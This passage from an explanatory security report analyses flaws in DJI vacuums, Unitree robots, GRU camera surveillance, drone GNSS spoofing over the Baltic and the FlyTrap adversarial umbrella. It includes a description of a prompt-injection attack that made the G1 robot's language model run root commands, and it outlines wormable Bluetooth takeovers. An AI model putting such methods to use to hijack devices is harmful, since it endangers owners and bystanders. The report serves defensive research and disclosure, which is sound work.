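He also tried it on a vacuum belonging to a journalist at The Verge, the technology magazine to which he had reported the flaw. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, Azdoufal used only the vacuum's 14-digit serial number to find it from another country, see that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and produce an accurate map of the house. Someone checking the owner's app at that moment would probably have seen an ordinary cleaning run.

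The flaw was in DJI's servers, not in the software that steers the vacuum. The AI coding assistant made the flaw easier to find by doing much of the work of decoding the app's messages.

### Authentication and authorisation

A server that passes commands to a fleet must separately check who is connecting (authentication) and what that person may do (authorisation). Here, authorisation covers whose messages they may read and which devices they may command. Azdoufal authenticated with his own token, but DJI's servers did not properly check what he was authorised to do.

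The Romo exchanges messages with DJI through a broker, a server that sorts and forwards them. Each message has a topic, a label identifying the device and subject, and programs receive messages by subscribing to their topics. The broker should check that a customer owns the device before accepting a subscription. According to DroneXL, DJI's broker had no such check, so anyone who had logged in could subscribe to all customers' topics at once.

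Encryption did not help because it protects a message only while it travels between two points. Someone listening in on a household's Wi-Fi could not have read the vacuum's traffic. But the broker has to read a message's topic to pass the message on, and it then sends the contents to every subscriber over that subscriber's own encrypted connection. Azdoufal's program was one of those subscribers, so it could decrypt and read other people's data.

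An earlier DJI flaw was a failure of authentication. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, found that an attacker who obtained a certain cookie, a small file that identifies a user to a website, could pose as that user. This gave the attacker access to the victim's DJI apps, web account and FlightHub account, which companies use to manage their drones. The attacker needed a cookie from each victim, whereas one legitimate login was enough to reach the whole fleet of Romos.

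A drone unit could have the same weakness. Suppose a brigade's drones all send their video through one broker, which checks only that whoever connects has a valid login. An enemy who captured one operator's tablet while it was still logged in could watch the video from every drone in the brigade without breaking any encryption. If the broker handled commands the same way, the enemy could also redirect the drones. A stricter broker would let headquarters read data from every drone but command none, and would let each operator read data from and command only the drones assigned to them. A captured tablet would then expose only that operator's drones.

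DJI is probably not the only company with this problem. Yarbo, which makes robots for gardens and driveways, says it is changing its topic permissions to reduce "fleet-level shared access" and to limit what each credential can access.

### DJI's response

According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the problem in late January during a routine internal review, and two independent researchers then reported it through DJI's reward programme. The flaw also affected some of the company's power stations, which are large portable batteries. DJI fixed the flaw with updates that required nothing from owners. It attributed the activity it had seen mainly to researchers' tests and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. In a statement to The Verge, DJI admitted to "a backend permission validation issue", meaning a failure of authorisation. Azdoufal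 received $30,000, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

All the vacuums depended on one set of servers, which made the flaw serious but also let DJI protect every customer quickly by correcting those servers. Viasat had no such option once its modems had lost the contents of their memory.

DJI's finding that nobody misused the data is harder to assess. An intruder would have looked like a customer with a valid token who subscribed to a large number of topics. DJI could have detected this afterwards only if the broker had logged subscriptions, and its statement does not describe the company's logs.

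DJI also said that the Romo holds three security certifications, including one to the main European standard for connected consumer products. If it already held them when the flaw was present, the certification testing missed a mistake that one customer found by accident. A laboratory that tests a single vacuum can check its passwords and encryption and still miss this kind of error, which shows only when someone tries to reach one customer's device with another customer's credential. An army that buys certified equipment would also need to test for such access on the supplier's servers.

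### One flaw in four walking robots

Unitree, another Chinese company, is among the largest makers of walking robots by volume. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of the company's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), this was the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

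The flaw was in the set-up routine. When an owner first connects a robot to Wi-Fi, a phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robot accepted any message encrypted with the right key, but all the robots used the same key, which Makris had published in July. The robot also did not check the contents of these messages, so an attacker could insert commands, which the robot then ran with full administrator rights.

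The flaw extended across the fleet because the robots shared both a key and their firmware. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to guess, but someone who has read the key out of one robot already has it for the others. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe this as an effective key strength of zero bits. They also found that a second key, which protects the G1's configuration files, was the same in every unit they checked.

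Shared firmware spreads the programming mistake in the same way. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a public register of security flaws, reports that all of Unitree's models use code descended from one original codebase, which has since split into humanoid and four-legged branches. A mistake in the shared code therefore appears in both kinds of robot. Sharing code saves Unitree work, and one fix can work for every model, provided it reaches the robots.

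A shared key is a bigger problem for an army than for a warehouse because the enemy regularly gets hold of the army's equipment. When a drone or ground robot breaks down in enemy territory, the enemy has time to take it apart in a laboratory. If all the robots share one key, the enemy learns how to get into those still in service, whereas with separate keys it learns only how to get into the robot it already has.

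Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless judged the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. This is hard to reconcile with their own results. When comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, they even credit it with having no built-in secrets, although their main finding is that it has built-in keys. The very low industry average may partly explain their judgment.

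They also recorded the G1 sending data to its maker's servers every five minutes without telling the operator. The data included its battery state, orientation, joint torque and temperature, and running services. The robot has microphones, a camera and a laser scanner, and they argued that it could be used to spy on meetings and map buildings, but they could not confirm that it had sent any sound or pictures. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, the company behind the AI security tool that the paper recommends as a defence, so the company has a commercial interest in the paper's warnings.

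### From one robot to the next

Makris and Finisterre warned that their attack could spread without human help. A robot under an attacker's control could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over, and each of those could do the same. They had demonstrated less than this in public, and the sample attack they released only restarts a robot. Makris described the other effects as possibilities, including hidden code that copies data out of the robot and blocks new firmware. The GCVE entry classifies the attack as a proof of concept and as not automatable, meaning that an attacker could not reliably automate every step. This fits poorly with the warning that the attack could spread by itself.

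Later demonstrations supported the warning. OODA Loop reports that at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, a hijacked robot used short-range radio to infect another that had no network connection. Responding to the September disclosure, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. According to Pandaily (2025), it also said that its robots work offline by default. Working offline protects a robot from attackers on the internet, but an infected robot nearby could still reach it by short-range radio.

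Unitree's record gave owners reason to doubt the company. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that in the spring of 2025, after researchers had found a backdoor in the older Go1 model, Unitree said newer models such as the Go2 and the humanoids were more secure and not affected. That may have been true of the backdoor, but less than six months later the new flaw affected those same models. Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree about the flaw in May, and the company stopped answering them after July. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, and told IEEE Spectrum that they ignored him.

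How fast an infection would spread depends mostly on how many new robots each infected one meets. Suppose that one robot is infected at the start, and that every infected robot meets and infects *c* healthy ones an hour. Each hour the total is multiplied by 1 + *c*, so after *t* hours it is

*(1 + c)^t*

| Hours since the first infection | Infected robots at two new infections each per hour | Infected robots at one new infection each per hour |
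|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 |

Halving the contacts cuts the number of infected robots after five hours from 243 to 32, because the reduction compounds every hour. Repairing half of the robots at random would have the same effect. Each infected robot would still meet two others an hour, but on average one of them would be immune. Patching or replacing even part of a fleet therefore helps, and a fleet of mixed designs is harder to infect for the same reason.

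The spread among real robots would soon differ from these figures. In a fleet of 100, the faster infection would run out of healthy robots during the fifth hour, and it would slow down before that as more of its meetings were with robots already infected. Robots that always stand beside the same neighbours would infect only those neighbours unless somebody moved them around. In an army, this would be likely to happen at a repair workshop, which brings together robots from units that otherwise never meet.

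Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to switch Bluetooth off and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks until a proper fix was available. In the formula, switching off Bluetooth reduces *c* to zero for this attack.

### Attacks by radio and through the robot's AI

In most of these cases the attackers ignored the AI on the device, but a team from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, attacked it directly. Their target, Unitree's G1 robot, uses a large language model to turn spoken requests into actions. In December 2025, at a congress in Hamburg, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a way to make that model run system commands with full administrator rights by saying or typing a single sentence. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker words an input so that the model follows it as an instruction it should have refused. In *Skynet Starter Kit*,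 they report that combining this attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service gave them control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and loudspeaker.

Attackers could get in through the language model because Unitree had connected it to software that could run commands on the robot. Fooling an image model produces a wrong label that a person or another system still has to act on, whereas this model could carry out the attacker's request itself. The team put G1 sales at more than 50,000, according to heise's *39C3*, but a botnet of thousands of robots remained theoretical.

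The team also took control of a G1 through the unencrypted, weakly authenticated radio link to its handheld controller. Unitree told them that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware, so owners of existing robots cannot get the link repaired, even with a software update. Any force that buys thousands of drones with a weak radio chip would have the same problem.

Qu demonstrated such a takeover to a reporter, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. About a minute after he began, the light on a Unitree humanoid's head changed from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging a fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly.

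### The flaws reported in August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take complete control of a G1. One uses the robot's local network to reach its AI chatbot, which accepted uploaded files with almost no checks. This attack exploits an ordinary mistake in the software around the AI model, not the model itself. The other starts over Bluetooth and, as first reported, worked on any G1 in range.

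The Bluetooth attack partly repeats DJI's mistake. The robot will give any nearby device an encrypted package containing the key that protects its connections, and only Unitree's cloud can decrypt the package. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the cloud did this for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. The 2025 flaw let an attacker reuse one robot's key on others, whereas this attack required a new key for each robot, which the attacker could request from the cloud.

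Laflamme said the attack could spread from robot to robot. He had tested it on two robots in the same room, which shows that it can pass from one to another but not how far it would spread in a warehouse. *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), from the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits, summarised the attack as spreading "indefinitely", which goes well beyond what he tested.

Unitree responded better than it had the year before. It added the missing ownership check between July and early August, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. But the Bluetooth weaknesses are in the robot's firmware, and The Hacker News could not confirm in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that any released version fixed them. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists firmware up to version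 1.5.2 as affected in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026).

The new check stops strangers from obtaining a robot's key, but owners can still get the keys to their own robots. If a company has registered 40 robots to a single account, someone who steals that account's password could presumably obtain all 40 keys.

According to Laflamme, an intruder could also spy through a G1's camera and microphones, replace the AI models it uses for vision or plant a backdoor in them, and switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). He did not report tampering with a model, but an intruder with administrator rights can change any file on the robot, including the vision model. An intruder could therefore deliver an altered model over short-range radio instead of through an update server. This would leave no trace on the server, so the owner would have to check the file on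 each robot.

### Cameras on the supply routes into Ukraine

The people who broke into the vacuums and walking robots were mostly researchers, who reported what they found. In May 2025, 21 intelligence and security agencies from 11 countries described a wartime campaign by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025) attributes it to the GRU's unit 26165, which security companies know as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The unit had been breaking into companies that carry aid to Ukraine by air, sea and rail. The agencies concluded that it had probably also used private cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track the aid.

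The attempts to access cameras began as early as March 2022. The unit's servers sent requests to large numbers of internet-connected cameras, trying manufacturers' published default passwords and, it seems, guessed ones. If a password worked, the camera returned a still picture and some technical details. The unit did not have to install anything on the camera or alter it.

The agencies had a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit had targeted. Cameras in Ukraine accounted for 81.0 per cent of the attempts, Romania for 9.9 per cent, Poland for 4.0 per cent, Hungary for 2.8 per cent, Slovakia for 1.7 per cent and other countries for 0.6 per cent. The agencies did not say how many cameras the unit accessed, so reports that Russia hacked 10,000 cameras would overstate the evidence. The sample may cover only part of the campaign, so the unit may have targeted more cameras.

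The locations fit the purpose, since four of the five named countries are NATO and EU members that border Ukraine, and Western aid has to cross one of their borders or come by sea. The unit also looked in the freight companies' accounts for shipping records, which listed the sender and recipient, the train, ship or aircraft number, the container numbers, the route and the cargo. These records show what should arrive and by which route, and a camera at the border can show whether it has come and how many lorries are waiting behind it. Together they would let an officer in Moscow estimate when a load of ammunition will reach a depot, although the agencies did not report any particular attack that relied on this.

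The owner of such a camera can still control it and see its footage, and the army's own map of its convoys stays correct. But a transport officer who assumes that nobody outside the army knows the schedule will underestimate the likelihood of an attack on the railway.

This is also hard for the army to address, because most of these cameras belong to other people. Kott, Swami and West, in describing the Internet of Battle Things, expected armies to use civilian devices they do not own. In this campaign, the GRU did so on its enemy's territory. A shopkeeper whose camera faces a railway yard is not harmed when a stranger looks through it, and so has little reason to check who has logged in.

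The agencies advise owners to replace cameras that no longer get updates and install updates on the rest. Owners who do not need remote access should switch it off, and those who do should allow it only through a firewall and a VPN with a proper login. The agencies also recommend turning off features that let people view a camera anonymously and checking the login records for visits the owner cannot explain. Changing the default password would have stopped part of the campaign.

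The agencies describe no AI on the cameras, and the unit could do all this without any. AI would matter more for analysing the images, because thousands of cameras produce far more than a team of analysts can look at. Image-recognition software could search them for military lorries or a particular number plate. Some edge AI cameras do this themselves, and an intruder could take the resulting list of vehicles and times, which is much smaller than the video and easier to copy unnoticed.

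Better passwords would block only part of this surveillance, because the unit also used legitimate municipal services such as traffic cameras, which anyone may watch without breaking in. A town can take such a feed offline or delay it by an hour, though this would inconvenience drivers. If it does not, the convoy's planners can cover the loads, vary the crossings and assume that the enemy sees the lorries pass.

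## Drones misled through their sensors

On 7 May 2026 a drone hit an oil depot in eastern Latvia. Ukraine's foreign minister later said that the drones that entered Latvia that month were Ukrainian drones aimed at targets in Russia, and that Russian radio signals had diverted them. If he is right, nobody broke into these drones, whereas the robots and cameras in the earlier cases were breached. Attackers can also mislead a drone through its camera. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used a printed umbrella to make commercial drones fly towards the person they were following.

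### How a false position becomes a false course

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. The signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a transmitter on Earth can overpower them. Jamming covers them with noise and leaves the receiver without a position. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) explains that spoofing sends stronger, counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. The receiver then calculates a wrong position.

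A jammed drone can still navigate by compass and speed, but small errors add up. Some of Ukraine's targets near the Baltic were up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Over that distance, a one-degree heading error puts a drone about 17 kilometres off its route.

Spoofing can turn a drone off its route even if its instruments work perfectly. Suppose a drone is flying north along a route 30 kilometres east of a border, and counterfeit signals shift its calculated position 40 kilometres to the east. The autopilot steers west to correct the apparent error. By the time the calculated position is back on the route, the drone is actually 40 kilometres west of it and 10 kilometres across the border.

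The autopilot may register throughout that the drone is still heading for its target, as Lrytas' *„Politico“: klastingas V. Putino planas Baltijos šalyse subliuško* (2026) points out. If the drone has a radio link, it also sends the false position to its operators, who then see it on course on their map and have no reason to intervene.

The same interference affects civilian machines. Robot lawnmowers in Lithuania have driven out of their owners' gardens, according to Kurier Wileński's *Bunt maszyn. Kosiarki uciekają z posiadłości. Rewolucja?* (2026). These mowers use their satellite position to stay within a virtual boundary, and have no fence or wire to stop them. A drone programmed never to enter Estonia could likewise cross the border if it relied on a spoofed position.

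### Drones over the Baltic states in 2026

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its attacks on the Russian oil ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, near the borders of Estonia and Finland. Within about 48 hours in late March, one drone came down in each of the three Baltic states. The one in Estonia hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, while Ukraine was attacking the port. Estonia's security service said the drone was Ukrainian.

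The drones that entered Latvia on 7 May came from the direction of Russia. The one that fell on the depot in Rēzekne damaged four storage tanks, according to the Latvian armed forces (cited in Dovhaniuk, *Several drones from Russia flew into Latvia*). The tanks were empty, but Latvia's defence minister and prime minister both resigned over the incident (WTOP News, *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, 2026).

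On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia. The Estonian defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said it had probably been heading for a target in Russia, and a Ukrainian spokesman apologised. The next day an air alert in Vilnius closed the airport and sent residents and members of parliament into shelters. Defense News attributes the alert to a drone and Russian interference. WTOP News reports only that the authorities had warned of unidentified drones in neighbouring Belarus, so possibly no drone entered Lithuania.

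Two more drones approached or crossed Estonia's border on 1 September, and Turkish jets took off in response, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania reports no incidents as drones enter Estonian airspace* (2026). On 15 September, NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania for the first time. Lithuanian officials said in WXXI News' *NATO jets shoot down a drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026) that it had been in the country's airspace for about 30 minutes and was probably carrying explosives.

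Lithuanian President Gitanas Nausėda said the next day that the drone was most likely Russian and aimed at Ukraine, and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted it, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026).

On the night of 10 to 11 November, a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly entered Poland, then returned to Lithuania and went on to Latvia. NATO jets twice failed to shoot it down. A military official thought something might have disrupted the drone during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night. Its type was still unknown when Daily Baltic published *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026).

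### Steering or a side effect

Lithuania's communications regulator counted 36 Russian spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad in May 2026, up from three in early 2025. Its deputy head, Darius Kuliešius, said they could falsify positions up to 450 kilometres away but did not explain how this range was measured (Reuters, *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, 2026). Two days later, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman asked Europe to "present at least some evidence" (Reuters, *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals*).

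Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced satellite-navigation interference in the Baltic to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad, both beside known Russian electronic-warfare units. The UN's civil aviation agency passed a resolution that places the source of jamming and spoofing on Russian territory, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *ICAO condemns Russia for GNSS interference undermining global aviation safety*. According to Channel 24's *Дроны падают, корабли теряют ориентацию* (2026), Moscow has also defended the interference as protection against Ukrainian drones, which is hard to reconcile with denying it.

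The range of 450 kilometres says less about drones than it seems to. Satellite-navigation frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a ground transmitter can reach. The limit in kilometres is roughly

*4.1 × (√transmitter height + √receiver height)*

with both heights in metres. A transmitter on a 50-metre mast can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 440 kilometres away, but a drone at 500 metres from only about 120. Unusual weather can extend this. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, and Auvere more than 500. If spoofing diverted the drones that landed there, either they went astray much earlier or the transmitters were closer, perhaps near the ports that Russia was defending.

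Officials also disagree about whether Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Lithuania's foreign minister says it does, and his Ukrainian counterpart, Andrii Sybiha, says Ukraine's investigations proved it. Russia denies steering them and says the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace, a claim all three Baltic governments reject. In March, Military Times wrote that it was unclear whether the incursions were intentional or a by-product of Russian defences.

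A by-product seems the simpler explanation. To protect a port, Russia only has to make drones miss, and almost any false position will do. To send a drone to a chosen place in Latvia, it would have to know where the drone was and keep adjusting the false signal. Kuliešius said that the interference peaks during Ukrainian attacks, which fits both explanations. But if Nausėda is right, Ukrainian jamming or spoofing sent a Russian drone into Lithuania in September, and nobody suggests that Ukraine intended that. Russia could still be content with the results, or exploit them deliberately in some cases.

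### What the defenders see

Radar shows an aircraft's position, speed and direction, which officers use to judge whose it is and what it will do. A spoofed Ukrainian drone that flies out of Russia towards a Latvian town looks like a Russian attack. Myronyshena's *Latvia says Russian drones entered airspace* reported on the morning of 7 May that Latvian officials had not confirmed who launched the drones that had entered the country, although its headline called them Russian. According to Censor.NET's *Two drones crashed in Latvia near the border with Russia*, the defence minister thought they might be Ukrainian but called this speculation.

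On Endsley's three levels, the Latvian officers' perception was sound, because they had the drones on radar. They struggled with comprehension, because the drones' direction reflected the interference and not the intentions of whoever had launched them. Interference also makes projection harder. Nobody watching the November drone could have predicted its turn into Poland and back by asking what an attacker would want to hit.

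A drone identified as friendly can still be dangerous, since it may be carrying explosives meant for a refinery that can kill people in Rēzekne. Shooting it down can also cause harm on the ground. Latvia did not fire on 7 May because officers could not be sure of avoiding harm to civilians and infrastructure, and in November the jets held their fire near Kaunas because the drone was over an urban area. When they fired later, a missile missed and its fragments fell in the Biržai district.

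The owner's identity matters more for the diplomatic response. A Russian attack could lead to emergency consultations in NATO, whereas a stray Ukrainian drone calls for a conversation with Kyiv. Governments may have to decide while many other objects are still in the air. On the November night, defenders were also tracking three other drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Software that identifies aircraft automatically would have to work from the same ambiguous tracks.

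Lithuania has asked Ukraine for information about stray drones. Advance notice of routes would help more, because an officer could compare an unknown track with Ukraine's planned routes. But Ukraine would then have to share the timing of an attack with several other governments, and a badly spoofed drone may be far from any planned route.

### How an umbrella pulls a drone closer

The signals over the Baltic acted on navigation receivers, and the accounts of these incidents describe no attack on AI. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked an AI model directly through a drone's camera. Their targets were drones that follow a person automatically, which hobbyists use for filming and some American police departments use for tracking people. Such a drone works in a loop:

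1. The operator selects a person on the screen. A neural network called a tracker stores that part of the image as a template.
2. In each new frame, the tracker looks for the best match to the template and draws a box round it, with a confidence score.
3. The control software moves the drone to keep the box in the centre of the frame. It also flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size as at the start.

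The third step is how the drone keeps its distance. The most common version of this control rule does not measure distance directly. It relies on the fact that things look smaller when they are further away:

*size in the image = focal length × real size ÷ distance*

If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone follows until the box is back to its original size. But the box also shrinks if the tracker encloses something smaller than the person, and the control rule can't distinguish the two cases.

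The person being followed hides behind an open umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern printed on the umbrella is an adversarial example that makes the tracker draw a small box around part of the umbrella with high confidence. The control software reacts as if the person had moved away, so the drone approaches.

Take a person 1.8 metres tall, an umbrella 1.2 metres across and a drone 12 metres away, with a focal length of 1,200 pixels. The person is 180 pixels tall in the image, so the control software will keep the box at 180 pixels. The umbrella is 120 pixels across. If the pattern makes the tracker enclose only half its width, the box shrinks to 60 pixels, as if the person were 36 metres away. The drone flies forward until half an umbrella fills 180 pixels, which happens at 4 metres. Xie and colleagues prove the general rule:

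*final distance = (umbrella size ÷ person size) × shrink rate × starting distance*

The shrink rate here is the fraction of the umbrella's length that the box covers, in this case one half. Elsewhere the paper defines it by area, which gives a different number, since a box half as long and half as wide has a quarter of the area.

A simple pattern draws the drone in only part of the way, because the tracker settles on one fixed patch, such as a shape resembling a standing person, and the drone halts once that patch looks large enough. To bring it closer, the researchers used a computer simulation of the whole approach to optimise the pattern for a series of distances, which produced smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. As the camera gets nearer and sees finer detail, the tracker encloses an ever smaller part of the umbrella.

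### Results on research models and commercial drones

The first physical tests used four open-source trackers whose inner workings the researchers knew. For safety, a person carried the drone forward instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had returned to its original size. The nested pattern, which the team tested against two of the trackers, brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the simpler patterns never did.

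The same tests gave success rates of 100 per cent for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the seven starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres. If they were evenly spaced, four of them were already within range.

The tests on three commercial drones are better evidence of a practical danger, because the researchers did not know how the drones' trackers worked and the drones flew by themselves. Each drone made ten flights.

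| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already within range | already within range | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already within range | already within range | 80% |

In one demonstration the team caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, and in another a person knocked down the HoverAir with the patterned umbrella. The Mini 4 Pro's screen showed its tracking box shrinking onto part of the pattern. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so the effect depended on the pattern and not only on hiding the person. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has.

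With only ten flights, six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. The only printed umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had the simple human-like pattern. The nested pattern did best against known trackers but transferred poorly to others, so an attacker who wants the stronger effect probably has to obtain the same model of drone and study its tracker first, which an army that regularly captures enemy drones could do.

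The umbrella worked well at up to 20 metres, the usual limit for following a person with a consumer drone, and some patterns worked at 30 or 40 metres. In simulation, it still worked with a pointing error of about 10 degrees but was much less effective at 30 degrees. The person also has to notice the drone in time. Some police drones have zoom cameras that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, much farther than the distances tested.

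A military drone that follows a vehicle at a safe distance might use the same control rule, but an attack drone in its final approach is already meant to close in. The technique would more likely be used to capture a reconnaissance drone intact. If the drone's fleet shares one key, as Unitree's robots did, capturing one could expose the rest.

### Defences that rely on the same camera

Xie and colleagues also tested the attack against three published defences that look for inconsistencies. One of them, PercepGuard, checks whether the box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases against the ordinary pattern, but in only 2.8 per cent after the researchers redesigned the pattern to give the false box human proportions.

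VOGUES compares the tracker with a second model that detects objects and a third that estimates body posture. It did better, with an alarm rate of 88.8 per cent for the ordinary pattern and 52.4 per cent for a redesigned one, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3 per cent of harmless umbrellas. An operator who followed its warnings would often break off because somebody had opened an ordinary umbrella, but ignoring the warnings would mean missing the attack.

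VisionGuard checks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own movement and does not use the image. The umbrella produces a smooth approach, much like following a person who is walking away, and VisionGuard failed to detect it at every setting. This is the weakest of the three results because it comes from a simulation with a single attack sequence. The researchers also did not test the redesigned patterns on commercial drones.

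PercepGuard and VOGUES depend on the same camera as the tracker. Adding models doesn't provide independent evidence if they all analyse an image the attacker has altered. A laser rangefinder would be a more useful addition. In the example above, the size of the box implies a distance of 36 metres, while the laser would measure about 12. An attacker might be able to deceive the laser too, but would need something other than a printed pattern.

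### Replacing satellites with cameras

Ukraine is responding to spoofing by making its drones less dependent on satellites. Its newer long-range models have antennas that filter out fake signals, plus cameras and inertial sensors that keep them on course when satellite navigation fails. Ukraine unveiled one such drone, the Sichen, in April 2026, according to Defense News. A drone can also find its position by matching its camera's view to a stored map.

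A radio transmitter cannot fake the camera view that a drone uses for map-matching, but people on the ground can change what the camera sees, and snow or smoke can do so without anyone intending it. *FlyTrap* shows that a printed object can mislead a drone's vision model outdoors, and that the error can pass straight into the flight controls. It does not show that an umbrella could defeat map-matching, because following a person and recognising terrain are different tasks.

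Replacing satellite navigation with camera-based navigation still looks favourable for a long-range drone. One transmitter can mislead every unprotected satellite receiver within reach at once, even if its crew doesn't know the drones are there. The umbrella affects one drone, at close range, while somebody points it. To mislead map-matching along a route of several hundred kilometres, an attacker would probably have to alter many landmarks or gain access to the stored map or the model. Camera-based navigation looks less favourable for a small drone hovering over enemy troops, because the troops are close enough to put patterns in front of its camera.

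### Checking one sensor against another

A drone that carries several kinds of sensor can compare their readings. Inertial sensors measure the drone's own acceleration and rotation, from which software calculates how far it has moved since its last known position. These sensors need no outside signal, so radio interference cannot falsify their readings, though researchers have disturbed gyroscopes with sound. However, small measurement errors accumulate in the calculated position.

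Suppose an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. After *t* seconds, the calculated position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres. The software also allows 20 metres for ordinary satellite error, so it rejects a satellite position only if it differs from the inertial one by more than

*20 + 0.005 × t²* metres

One false signal makes the position jump by 2,000 metres at once, while another starts with no error and gradually pulls the position away by 0.0025 × *t*² metres.

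| Time since the last trusted position | Difference the software allows | Sudden jump | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m | 2,000 m: rejected | under 1 m: accepted |
| 1 minute | 38 m | 2,000 m: rejected | 9 m: accepted |
| 10 minutes | 1,820 m | 2,000 m: rejected | 900 m: accepted |
| 30 minutes | 16,220 m | 2,000 m: accepted | 8,100 m: accepted |

The jump is easy to detect early on, because no drone can move 2 kilometres in a second and the inertial sensors register no such movement. The drift is never large enough to stand out from the errors the software has to allow for, yet after half an hour the drone is 8 kilometres from where it should be. Long jamming is harmful even if the drone stays on course, because after 30 minutes without a trusted position the inertial sensors are too inaccurate to rule out even the jump (last row).

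Many navigation systems make the drift harder to detect because they keep correcting the inertial estimate with satellite positions. Each small false step the software accepts shifts the estimate it uses to check the next one. More accurate inertial sensors would let the software allow a smaller difference between the two, but they cost more, which adds up for a force that launches dozens of drones in a night.

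A drone can use its camera to detect a false satellite position. Suppose it recognises a bridge after five minutes, when the satellite position is 225 metres out. If the drone can use the bridge to fix its position to within 100 metres, the software can reject the satellite position. The drone can also restart its inertial calculation from the bridge, which narrows the allowed difference again. Over open sea or unbroken forest there may be no landmark to recognise.

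Comparing sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Russian transmitters block and falsify signals from both the American GPS and the European Galileo satellites, so a receiver that uses both does not have two independent sources. In May and June 2026, Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications recorded large disruptions across all satellite-navigation bands on about 70 per cent of days, according to Channel 24. Positions from neighbouring drones don't provide an independent check either if the same transmitter has misled them all, or if one of the drones is sending false data.

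Software can detect that two sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong. A drone filming a street can hover and alert its operator, but a strike drone hundreds of kilometres from home may be out of contact, so its owners have to choose a rule before launch, such as continuing on the inertial estimate or turning away from the nearest border. They can also choose a route that leaves more room for error. Pevkur asked Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", and on a route 100 kilometres from the border, the false shift of 40 kilometres would not have taken the drone into Estonia.

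## Poisoned learning in a drone swarm

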